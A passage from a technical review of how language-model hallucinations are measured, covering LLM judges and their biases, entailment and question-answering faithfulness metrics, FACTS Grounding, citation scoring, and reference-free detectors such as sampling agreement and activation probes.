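The instructions can have a much larger effect, because they define what counts as a hallucination. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, University of Helsinki, 2026) measured this effect on 900 answers. Three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, each answered the same 300 questions, drawn in roughly equal numbers from TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA.

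One annotator labelled every answer, first comparing it with the reference answers and then looking up specific details that they didn't cover. A second annotator labelled 300 of the answers independently and agreed with the first on 90.3%. Seven language models then judged the same answers under two criteria. For an answer a and a set of reference answers R, these are:

y_faith(a, R) = 1 if ∃ c ∈ claims(a) such that R ⊭ c, otherwise 0

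y_fact(a, R) = 1 if ∃ c ∈ claims(a) such that R ⊨ ¬c, or c is specific and false, otherwise 0

A value of 1 means that the answer is a hallucination. The symbol ∃ means "there is", R ⊭ c means that the reference answers don't support claim c, and R ⊨ ¬c means that they contradict it. If the question is about the capital of France and the reference answer is "Paris", the criteria disagree only about true additions:

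| Answer | Faithfulness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | not a hallucination | not a hallucination |
| Paris, which lies on the Seine | hallucination | not a hallucination |
| Paris, founded in 1887 | hallucination | hallucination |
| Lyon | hallucination | hallucination |

The annotators used the correctness criterion and found hallucinations in 51% of Mistral-7B's answers. The judges flagged these shares of the same 300 answers:

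| Judge | Faithfulness instruction | Correctness instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.0% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 89.3% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 68.7% | 46.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.3% | 52.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.0% | 35.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 58.3% | 12.7% |

Under the faithfulness instruction, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 answers that the annotator judged free of hallucination. Under the correctness instruction, it flagged 40 of those 147 and missed 17 of the 153 hallucinated answers.

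Claude Opus 4.7 hardly changed. It apparently accepted many true additions even when instructed to flag anything the reference didn't support. This brought its verdicts closer to the human labels here, but it would be a fault in a judge meant to measure faithfulness. Valjakka and colleagues did not establish why the two leading models behaved so differently.

The small models that the researchers ran themselves made more mistakes. Llama-3-8B missed 117 of the 153 hallucinated answers under the correctness instruction. Every judge, including Llama-3-8B, had passed a check with six simple cases, so passing such a check is weak evidence of how well a judge performs on real answers.

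Errors in opposite directions sometimes cancelled out. With a longer version of the correctness instruction, GPT-5-nano flagged the same number of Llama-3-8B's answers as the annotator did, although 48 of its 300 verdicts were wrong.

The two main prompts also differed in layout, since only the correctness prompt had detailed rules and a decision tree. To separate the effects, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a structured faithfulness prompt and a short correctness prompt, and ran GPT-5-mini with all four. The number of verdicts, out of 900, that differed from the annotator's was:

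| Criterion | Short prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 279 | 332 |
| Correctness | 127 | 116 |

Switching to the correctness criterion removed more than half of the wrong verdicts, and adding structure after that made little difference. Evaluators measuring correctness can therefore get most of the benefit by telling the judge that true information missing from the reference isn't a hallucination.

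Another experiment tested whether true additions caused the false alarms. The researchers took 140 answers that both annotators judged free of hallucination and had GPT-5.6 Sol delete everything except the core answer. Two of the deletions failed a human check. For the other 138 answers, the average length fell from 48 words to 16, and the share that GPT-5-mini flagged under the faithfulness instruction fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. GPT-5-mini had flagged one answer that correctly named Melbourne as the city on the River Yarra, and stopped flagging it only after a remark that Melbourne is the capital of Victoria was deleted.

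The human check covered only whether the core answer was intact, so the remaining 23.2% may partly reflect additions that remained in the text. The experiment also changed length and content together, so it can't show how much length alone mattered.

The study covers only English questions with short reference answers, and the answers came from small models. It also relies mainly on one annotator. The best judges disagreed with that annotator on 12% to 14% of answers under the correctness instruction. A second annotator disagreed with the first on about 10% of the answers both labeled, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be human mistakes. The judges agreed less with the annotator on the 258 answers that were cut off by a length limit.

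### Text from the same model family

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked their own and one another's answers to medical questions without seeing which model had written each one. On average, judges ranked the two answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Hiding authorship therefore didn't remove the judges' preference for their own family's answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports that earlier research links this preference to how predictable a judge finds the wording.

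*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no such preference in any of three model families. It subtracted human scores from the judges' scores for the same answers, which removes real differences in quality. The medical study compared judges only with other judges, so it shows that judges from different families rank answers differently but not which ranking is right.

Both results concern the quality of answers, and a preference might be weaker when the judge only has to decide whether a fact is right. The Helsinki results include a small test of this, because two of the judges also wrote answers. Under the correctness instruction, Gemma-2-9B missed 33% of the hallucinated answers it had written itself, 28% of Llama-3-8B's and 40% of Mistral-7B's. Llama-3-8B missed 63% of its own, 51% of Gemma-2-9B's and 76% of Mistral-7B's. Neither judge missed its own hallucinations most often, but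 some models' errors may be harder to spot, so a judge from a family that isn't being tested is still the safer choice.

### Memory and evidence

A judge may disregard a reference answer that conflicts with what it learned in training. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones. For example, they changed the answer to a question about the best goalkeeper from Gianluigi Buffon to Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. The judges were supposed to grade by the altered reference, so they should have marked "Joyce John II" as correct.

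On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% with randomly chosen wrong ones. Judges were especially prone to reject answers that matched the wrong reference. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 percentage points on any of the four question sets. Larger models weren't consistently better, but a reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B lost 13.8 points on the science questions, compared with 49.3 for the standard version.

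Changing the prompt helped only partly. A stronger instruction to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's loss on the science questions from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points, though this helped when the wrong reference was plausible.

These swaps exaggerate the problem for ordinary tests, where most reference answers are right. Losses were also smaller with plausible references and on facts that change quickly. *Task Matters* (2025) found the same tendency in GPT-4o on 50 examples. It also suggested that newer models might be worse, but based this on GPT-5.2's results on other tasks, so the direct test of GPT-5 as a judge is better evidence.

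A judge without evidence may share the tested model's false beliefs, as FaStfact's judge may when it skips a search. If 10% of a model's answers are false, and the judge accepts 40% of those as true but rejects no true answers, the measured error rate is 6%. Such overlap is plausible. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a study of more than 350 language models that agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks. Putting evidence in the prompt can help the judge catch shared errors, if it follows the evidence.

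### Length, tone and citations

Judges agree less with people on long answers. Under the correctness instruction, the three best judges in the Helsinki study disagreed with the annotator on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, and on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. A longer answer gives both the judge and the annotator more to check, so the higher disagreement isn't necessarily a bias.

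Longer answers can receive harsher or more favourable verdicts. Extra text made GPT-5-mini more likely to flag an answer under the faithfulness instruction, but earlier studies cited by Lee and colleagues found that judges of overall quality favour longer answers. Judges also favoured answers without expressions of uncertainty, so in a factuality test a judge could be stricter with a correct but hedged answer than with a confident one.

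*Chain-of-Models* (2026) added misleading cues to factual multiple-choice questions, such as an appeal to authority or a suggestion that most people favoured an option. Accuracy ranged from 50.5% for DeepSeek-V3 with an authority cue to 97.0% for Kimi-K2.5 with a distracting one, and every model fell below 91% with at least one cue. When a second model from the same family checked the answer, it recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Among checkers from other families, which one worked best depended on the cue. An invented citation may mislead a judge as these cues did, which is a good reason to have the judge open the cited source, as in HalluHard.

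### Changes between runs and versions

The same judge can give different verdicts on identical input. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 50 pairs of answers ten times at temperature 0. Its verdict varied on ten of the pairs, though the same model won overall every time. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) compared two closely matched models and found that rerunning the judge changed 21.2% of the outcomes on individual prompts. The overall score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points between runs, but switching to a different judge moved it by up to four.

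Choosing the better of two similar answers is probably less stable than applying a clear rule to a single answer. In the test with the skipped files, a single verdict from Claude Opus 4.8 matched the majority of its eight verdicts 97.7% of the time. In the Helsinki study, GPT-5-mini judged all 900 answers twice with the same correctness prompt. It got 124 wrong the first time and 116 the second.

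Even small changes in a judge's scores matter when the models being judged have similar scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ran GPT-4o mini as the judge ten times on samples of answers. The uncertainty in its scores, including those for factual correctness, was about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring models in the ranking.

Taking the majority of several runs reduces random variation in a judge's verdicts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it took 11 runs on average for the majority to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from 50 runs. Repetition can't correct a systematic error, though, because a judge with the wrong criterion will usually make the same mistake each time.

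A provider may also change the model it serves under the same name. To detect this, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had 12 judges score the same 12 essays at the start of data collection, when the date changed, and at the end. One judge stopped responding partway through because its provider had restricted access. An evaluator can likewise have the judge rescore a fixed set of answers, and should choose a dated model version where the provider offers one.

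### Several judges

Some benchmarks, including FACTS Grounding, combine the verdicts of several judges. This works best if the judges make different mistakes. Kohli tested how well nine judges from seven model families could tell whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct.

Correlated errors reduce the information from a panel just as they do for claims within one answer. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they are worth about this many independent judges:

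n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise that figure above 2.6. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which tested judges on human preferences between answers, ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

Unanimous verdicts are therefore weaker evidence than they appear. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right about 99.99% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of these items may be unclear rather than misjudged, because Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagreed.

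The panel was about as accurate as its best member on these items (72.0%, against 71.8% for Qwen3-32B) and less accurate on a second set (77.7%, against 84.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5). The best judge differed between the two sets, and an evaluator can't identify it without human labels, so using a panel at least avoids depending on one badly chosen judge.

Judges from different companies may share errors because they learned from similar text or because they follow the same instructions. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models judged 84 cases that another type of judge had confidently got wrong. They repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected if their errors were independent. This may be because the wording of the criterion pointed every judge to the same answer, even where the human label was different.

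The Helsinki figures show that a shared instruction can badly mislead a panel of judges. Under the faithfulness instruction, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 144 of the 147 Mistral-7B answers without hallucinations, and GPT-5-mini wrongly flagged 117. Both must have flagged at least 114 of the same answers, so a majority vote of these two and any third judge would have wrongly flagged at least those 114 (78%). Comparing a sample of verdicts with human labels would reveal such an error, and can also allow the evaluator to correct the measured hallucination rate for it.

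## Checking text against a supplied source

When a model summarises a report or answers a question from retrieved documents, the evaluator already has the source text and only has to check faithfulness, meaning whether that text supports the output.

The evaluator should save the exact text that the model received. Suppose a model receives three paragraphs of a long report and produces a figure that isn't in them but happens to appear later in the report. A check against the whole report would count the figure as supported, even though it wasn't in the text the model received.

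A language model can judge this kind of output if it is prompted suitably. Before that was practical, researchers built smaller, faster checkers, and some of the problems they encountered also affect today's judges.

### Entailment metrics

A source entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever the source is. An entailment model takes two short texts and estimates the probability that the first implies the second. Researchers mostly train these models on pairs of sentences, and in early attempts to use them on a whole article and its summary, the models did barely better than guessing.

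Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, traced the failure to this difference in length. In one of their examples, nothing in a four-sentence article supported the last of three summary sentences. Given both texts whole, the model still put the probability of entailment at 0.91. Their method instead scores every pair of sentences and keeps the highest score for each summary sentence:

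| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Article sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The summary's score is the average of the bottom row, 0.67. In general, if E(i, j) is the probability that source passage i implies summary sentence j, and the summary has N sentences, then

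score = (1/N) × Σⱼ maxᵢ E(i, j)

Averaging sentence scores can hide an error in a longer summary. If one sentence in ten is unsupported, the average is still about 0.9, so an evaluator who wants to know whether a summary contains any error should look at the lowest sentence score instead.

Laban and colleagues tested several passage sizes on six collections of news summaries with human labels. The figures below are balanced accuracies, for which guessing gives 50%. In each case, they split the summary into sentences:

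| Source passage | Model trained on general sentence pairs | Model also trained on fact-checking data |
|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 57.4% | 73.1% |
| Paragraph | 65.2% | 72.6% |
| Two sentences | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| One sentence | 70.3% | 72.1% |

Short passages helped the first model a lot but didn't help the second. The right passage size therefore depends on the checker, and a strong one may do best with the whole source. Passages also shouldn't be smaller than the text they have to support. Comparing single article sentences with whole summaries lowered the first model's accuracy to 58.7%, because one sentence rarely supports an entire summary.

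A second version of the method uses a small trained component to combine all the scores for a summary sentence, instead of taking only the highest. This made the method less sensitive to a single extreme score and raised accuracy from 72.1% to 74.4%.

### Question-answering metrics

Question-answering metrics turn the output into a set of questions. In QAGS (2020), one model writes questions about the summary, and a second model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source. The score depends on how well the answers match. QAFactEval, released a year later, keeps the same basic approach. In the paper's tests of different versions of each component, the model that writes the questions and the check for questions the source can't answer mattered most.

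QuestEval, another metric of this type, uses questions written from the summary to find statements that the source doesn't support. It also uses questions written from the source to find omissions, which are a different fault. In tests by Laban and colleagues, it scored 69.4%, behind both versions of their entailment method, though it did better on one of the six collections. It processed about 23 documents a minute, compared with more than 400 for the entailment method.

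The following made-up source and summary show how the two approaches differ. The source reads: "Inspectors closed the Eastport bridge in May after finding cracks. The council announced that repairs would cost £4 million. It later corrected the figure to £6 million. The mayor said the bridge could reopen in August." The summary has three sentences, and only the first is faithful. The entailment scores are plausible values for a sentence-by-sentence check:

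| Summary sentence | Highest entailment score | Question | Answer from summary | Answer from source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors closed the bridge after finding cracks. | 0.98 | What did inspectors find? | Cracks | Cracks |
| Repairs will cost £4 million. | 0.90 | How much will repairs cost? | £4 million | £6 million |
| The bridge will reopen in August. | 0.10 | When will the bridge reopen? | August | August |

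The entailment metric doesn't detect the wrong cost because it keeps only the best match for each sentence. The council's first announcement is a good match, so the later correction has no effect. The question-answering metric detects this error because the second model answers from the whole source. But it doesn't detect the change from "could reopen" to "will reopen", because the question is only about the date. Both metrics score the summary at about two-thirds, although only a third of its sentences are faithful.

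TRUE, a 2022 study, compared the two approaches on a common benchmark. It converted existing datasets from summarisation, dialogue, fact-checking and paraphrasing to a single yes-or-no label. Both approaches did well and had complementary strengths, as in the bridge example.

### Trained checkers and large models

Later researchers trained models for this task. AlignScore (2023) was trained on a mix of related tasks, including entailment, question answering and paraphrasing. It splits a long source into passages of a few hundred words and, like SummaC, keeps the best match for each sentence of the generated text. Vectara's hallucination leaderboard also uses a trained classifier.

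*MiniCheck* (2024) used GPT-4 to write training examples with realistic errors, including claims that a checker can verify only by combining several sentences. The resulting model is small, with 770 million parameters, but it matched GPT-4's accuracy on the LLM-AggreFact benchmark at a four-hundredth of the cost. The same researchers assembled the benchmark from existing datasets that cover summaries, answers from retrieved documents and claims written by people. In one of these datasets, RAGTruth, annotators marked the unsupported spans.

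Newer models have since beaten that result, and some of the benchmark's labels were wrong. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, sampled 11 datasets from LLM-AggreFact and added three others, two of which require complex reasoning. Four large models checked all 1,749 statements. If a model disagreed with the human label and gave reasons that passed an automatic review, two people examined the case. Of these 344 cases, 117 had a wrong label, 159 were ambiguous, and the model was wrong in the other 68.

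Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous cases produced a new benchmark, ClearFacts. Scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported statements:

| Checker | Original labels | ClearFacts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0% | 86.0% |
| o1 | 72.7% | 85.4% |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8% | 82.9% |
| MiniCheck, 7-billion-parameter version | 73.4% | 81.2% |

MiniCheck fell from second to fifth among the nine checkers compared. The corrections may have favoured large models somewhat, since people reviewed only labels that a large model had disputed. Adding nine worked examples to the prompt raised o1's score to 88.7%, the highest in the study.

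Liu and colleagues also took short claims from ClearFacts to test TriQua in 2026. Their best result was 87.6%, from Qwen3.5-122B, which judged each claim whole with a few worked examples. A much smaller model in the same series, Qwen3.5-35B, reached 86.2%. Liu and colleagues tested only open models, so the newest commercial ones may do better.

Scores in the high eighties may be close to the limit that the remaining label errors allow. Liu and colleagues read 50 claims that were labeled as supported and that Qwen3.5-122B accepted when checking them whole but rejected after they were split. Of these, 23 had a real fault, such as an overstatement, that both the label and the whole-claim check had missed.

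A high F1 score also doesn't guarantee an accurate hallucination rate. Qwen3.5-122B accepted only 3.6% of unsupported claims, but it rejected 19.2% of supported ones. If 5% of a summariser's claims were unsupported and the checker made mistakes at the same rates, the measured rate would be

0.05 × 0.964 + 0.95 × 0.192 = 23%

ClearFacts contains many difficult claims, so the distortion is probably smaller on ordinary summaries. But most claims in a good summary are supported, so if a checker wrongly flags even a modest share of them, the false alarms can outnumber the real errors.

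### FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding tests whether models keep to a document when they write long answers. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes its 1,719 prompts, about half of which are private. Each prompt contains a document, a request such as a summary or an explanation, and an instruction to use only the document. The documents cover finance, technology, retail, medicine and law. People wrote the requests, avoiding any that needed expert knowledge, mathematics or creative writing.

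Judges mark a response as grounded if the prompt supports every claim that needs support. A model could exploit this rule by giving vague answers. For example, if asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, it could answer that the company "faced challenges", which the prompt supports but which doesn't explain the fall. The judges therefore also check whether each response properly addresses the request, and those that don't are ineligible and count as inaccurate. The final score is the share of responses that are both grounded and eligible, averaged over the judges.

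The first version used Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges. Google DeepMind (2024) chose models from different companies to limit any bias toward a judge's own model family. GPT-4o accepted 98% of ungrounded responses with a prompt template taken from SimpleQA, but 32% with a prompt that required a structured answer, though it also rejected more grounded responses with the second prompt. Jacovi and colleagues picked the best of seven templates for each judge.

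The second version, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025, keeps the prompts but uses two newer judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. *The FACTS Leaderboard* compares them with human labels on 320 responses, of which people considered 252 grounded. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply these mistakes:

| Judge | Grounded responses rejected | Ungrounded responses accepted |
|---|---|---|
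| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42 of 252 | 35 of 68 |
| GPT-5 | 69 of 252 | 22 of 68 |

More than half of the responses that each of the two judges rejected were grounded, according to the human labels. On this sample, the judges' average score would be about 70%, compared with 79% from the human labels. A judge that accepted every response would therefore have been right 79% of the time, more often than either judge. The developers sensibly chose judges by macro F1, which is low for a judge that accepts everything.

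Among the 15 models in the December results, scores on the second version ranged from 29.3% for o4-mini to 74.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%, about the same as GPT-5. By 25 March 2026, GPT-5.2 led the leaderboard with 76.17% (Doroshenko, 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest*).

The top score fell from 83.6% at the first version's launch to 74.2% in the second version. The judges changed between versions, so the drop doesn't mean that models became less faithful, and scores from the two versions don't belong in the same ranking. Subtracting a score from 100% doesn't give a hallucination rate in the usual sense, because the remainder includes evasive answers and answers the judges wrongly flagged.

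### Hard cases

Some statements follow only from several passages together. If a report puts the cost of repairs at £6 million and, ten pages later, the government's share at half, a summary can correctly give that share as £3 million. A sentence-by-sentence check would reject this because no single sentence implies it. Small trained checkers also often misjudge such statements. On Hover, the part of ClearFacts that requires combining facts from several documents, MiniCheck scored 74.9% and o1 with worked examples scored 85.3%. Seo and colleagues raised another small model's score on Hover from 75.6% to 81.0% by adding artificial examples of this kind to its training data.

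Paraphrases are hard to check when they rely on background knowledge. In one ambiguous case from Seo and colleagues, the checker had to know that "Red Devils" and "United" both refer to Manchester United. Other cases involved rounding, such as 1,000 for 1,000.3, or a full name where the source gave only part of it. Two of the best models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed on 85.3% of the clear cases but only 69.2% of the ambiguous ones. The evaluator should write rules for these cases before checking begins.

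An evaluation also needs a rule for statements that are true but come from general knowledge rather than the source. Laban and colleagues used labels that count such statements as inconsistent with the source. FACTS Grounding is slightly more lenient because it exempts statements that don't need support, but each judge must decide which ones those are.

A checker that keeps only the highest score is more likely to find a false match in a long document. Suppose each irrelevant passage has a 0.1% chance of wrongly appearing to support a statement, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false match is 2% with 20 passages and 63% with 1,000. Retrieving a few relevant passages first reduces this risk, but retrieval may miss the passage needed to check the statement. A large model can read the whole document instead. FACTS Grounding provides limited evidence of how well this works,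 because its documents average only 2,500 tokens, though they can run to 32,000.

### Citation precision and recall

A citation can lead to a real document that doesn't support the sentence it's attached to, as often happened in HalluHard. To detect this mistake, the checker has to compare each claim with the cited passage alone. If it reads all the retrieved documents together, it may find support in a document that the model didn't cite.

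Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, adapted measures from earlier work on text citations:

coverage = checkable sentences with a citation / all checkable sentences

citation recall = claims fully supported by their citations / all claims with citations

citation precision = citations that help support their claim / all citations

Suppose an answer has five checkable sentences with one claim each. Two have a single supporting citation, a third has one supporting citation and one irrelevant one, and a fourth cites a real page that doesn't support it. The fifth has no citation. Coverage is 4/5, or 80%, because four of the five claims have a citation. Recall is 3/4, or 75%, because the citations support three of the four cited claims. Precision is 3/5, or 60%, because three of the five citations support their claims. Some evaluators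 count uncited claims as failures of recall, which would lower recall here to 60%.

A model can raise its recall by attaching every available source to every sentence, but this lowers its precision. If it cites sources only for its safest claims, its precision can rise, but its coverage falls. Wan and colleagues therefore multiply coverage by the F1 score of precision and recall, which gives 53% for this answer.

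Good answers can come with poor citations. Wan and colleagues asked models questions about videos and required them to cite the relevant moments. On the harder of two question sets, Gemini 3 Pro's answers were 86% accurate, but its citations had an F1 score of only 24.8%, based on human annotators' labels. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers were less accurate, at 72%, but its citations scored higher, at 32.5%. The annotators checked answers to only ten questions from each set, so the difference between the models could be due to chance.

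## Detecting errors without a reference and marking where they are

Evaluators can use reference-free detectors when they have no answer key or source document and searching the web for every claim is impractical. These detectors score each word, sentence or answer based on signs of error in the model's own behaviour. A higher score means an error is more likely.

### Agreement between samples

If a model has learned a fact, it should give the same answer each time it is asked, while invented details tend to vary between answers. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses this idea to detect errors from the model's text alone, so the method works with any chatbot.

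The evaluator generates the answer to check, then asks the same question 20 more times at a temperature of 1, so that the answers vary. A language model compares each sentence of the first answer with each new sample and decides whether the sample supports it. Support counts as 0, lack of support as 1, and an unclear reply as 0.5. If xᵢₙ is the result for sentence i and sample n, and there are N samples, then

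score(i) = (1/N) × Σₙ xᵢₙ

Manakul and colleagues tested this on 238 passages by GPT-3, mostly about people. Annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences and found errors in 73% of them. The method scored 93.4 at finding those sentences, on a scale where random guessing gets 73.0 and perfect detection gets 100. Its scores, averaged over each passage, had a correlation of 0.78 with the human labels, and 0.76 when it used only four samples. Replacing the samples with the opening of the relevant Wikipedia article raised the correlation to 0.86, so checking against a reference still works better when one is available.

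Sampling misses any falsehood that the model repeats consistently. Suppose a model writes a biography of Albert Einstein, and 20 further samples support its sentences as follows:

| Sentence | True? | Samples that support it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein was born in Ulm. | Yes | 20 | 0 |
| Einstein patented a refrigerator with Leo Szilard. | Yes | 6 | 0.70 |
| Einstein's landlord in Bern was a clockmaker named Keller. | No, invented | 1 | 0.95 |
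| Einstein failed mathematics at school. | No, a popular myth | 20 | 0 |

The method flags the invented landlord but gives the myth the same score as Einstein's birthplace. More samples wouldn't help, because the model would repeat the myth in them too. The refrigerator claim gets a high score only because most samples leave it out.

Semantic entropy, a related method, groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. The entropy is −Σ p log p, where p is the share of samples in each group. It is zero when every answer means the same thing, so this method also misses the myth. For long answers, one version turns each claim into a question and samples answers to that question. Bouchard and colleagues found that checking whether each sample implies the claim worked as well as or better than more complex methods.

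### Token probabilities and activations

A model assigns a probability to every token it could produce next. In an example from Manakul and colleagues, "footballer" is a very likely continuation of "Lionel Messi is a", while many professions are about equally likely after "John Smith is a". Detectors therefore look for low-probability tokens, or use perplexity, a measure based on the average log probability of the text.

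Using the probabilities a model assigned to its own text requires only one answer, but the evaluator must have access to those probabilities, which some commercial providers don't return. Another model's probabilities are a poor substitute. When Manakul and colleagues used LLaMA-30B to estimate the probabilities of GPT-3's text, the correlation with human labels fell from 0.57 to 0.22. A low probability can also reflect unusual wording rather than a doubtful fact.

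Other detectors read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that turns the activations h into a probability of error:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The evaluator needs labelled examples to train on and access to the model's internals, which usually means a model with published weights. A theoretical paper, *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), argues that reliable detection requires examples of both errors and correct statements.

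Researchers usually report a detector's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct item. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

High scores on existing benchmarks can be misleading. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on 12 open models. On some widely used benchmarks, a simple measure of text similarity was almost perfect without access to the model, because of how the benchmarks were built. When the study controlled for such flaws, most established methods performed close to chance. Only two trained probes consistently did better, one of them the researchers' own. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) found that every method analysed was close to random on data unlike its training data.

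### Marking the wrong words

A single score for an answer doesn't show which words are wrong. Span detectors learn to find those words from texts in which the errors are marked. RAGTruth, a 2024 dataset, contains nearly 18,000 answers that models wrote from supplied documents, with the unsupported spans marked by people. FAVA, a detector also from 2024, was trained on passages into which a language model had inserted errors of known types. Generating errors is cheaper than human annotation, but the inserted errors may not resemble the ones models make naturally.

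For training, each token is labelled 1 if it lies inside a marked span and 0 otherwise. The trained detector then gives every token a probability of being in such a span, and neighbouring tokens above a threshold form a span. LettuceDetect, a small model from 2025, was trained on RAGTruth this way. It takes the documents, question and answer together as input, and had an F1 of about 79% at deciding whether an answer contained any unsupported text. LettuceDetect and FAVA both compare the text with documents, so they are not reference-free, but the same labelling works for detectors that use only activations. Dubanowska and colleagues attribute much of the best detectors' performance on RAGTruth to a spurious correlation in the data, so results on it need some caution.

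Evaluators score a span detector by how far its spans overlap with the annotators'. Suppose a model writes that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in May 1932, when it actually opened in March. The annotator marks "May 1932", which has eight characters, and the detector marks only "May", which has three:

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The boundaries differ | 0 |
| Intersection over union | 3 / 8 | 0.38 |
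| Character F1 | 2 × 3 / (3 + 8) | 0.55 |
| Span Coverage F1 | The detector's span lies inside the annotator's | 1 |

People also disagree about where an error starts and ends. Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 dataset in 14 languages, keeps each annotator's spans separately. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) compared each annotator with the majority of the others on 154 English answers from Mu-SHROOM. The average character F1 was 0.65, and the average exact-match F1 was 0.29. A detector with a character F1 of 0.65 on these answers would therefore agree with the annotators about as well as they agree with one another.

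Belikova and Rykov proposed Span Coverage F1 so that a detector wouldn't lose points for marking fewer words than the annotator. But the metric gives a perfect score to a detector that marks a single character inside each annotated span, so evaluators should report it alongside a measure of overlap.

### Invented names and dates in long answers

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model is still writing. They had models write long factual answers. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each entity and labelled it supported, unsupported or lacking enough information. They counted entities with either of the last two labels as hallucinated.

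The researchers trained two kinds of probe, mostly on these answers and partly on trivia questions. One was a linear probe. The other also adjusted the model with LoRA, a method that adds a small number of trainable weights. The AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B was:

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
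| Trivia questions | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The researchers kept the medical and mathematical question sets out of training, and the probes still handled these unfamiliar datasets better than the results of Dubanowska and colleagues would suggest. The subjects weren't all new, though, because the training prompts covered topics such as how viruses copy their DNA. A probe trained on one model's answers typically lost only 0.02 to 0.04 when it checked another model's, though this requires running the text through the probe's own model. Probes trained only on short answers were about 0.10 behind on long ones.

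The labels contain errors, which limits how much these results can show. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. In a test on text with deliberately inserted mistakes, the labelling method found 81% of the mistakes and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. The same method labelled the long answers used for both training and testing, so a probe could score higher by learning the method's mistakes.

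Checking entities also misses some false statements about real ones. "Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity" contains no invented name, but Einstein won it mainly for his work on the photoelectric effect.

### From a score to a rate

To turn scores into a hallucination rate, an evaluator has to choose a threshold above which an item counts as an error. On long answers, the best probes found about 70% of hallucinated entities at a threshold that also flagged 10% of supported ones. If π is the true share of hallucinated entities, the share flagged is

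0.7π + 0.1(1 − π)

| True share hallucinated | Share flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.6% | 7% |
| 5% | 13% | 27% |
| 20% | 22% | 64% |
| 40% | 34% | 82% |

The AUROC can be the same in every row because it doesn't depend on how common errors are. The flagged share also changes with the threshold. A stricter threshold that found 40% of the hallucinated entities and flagged 2% of the others would lower the share in the second row from 13% to 3.9%. Correcting the share for missed and wrongly flagged entities requires human labels.

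### Detectors tested against faulty labels

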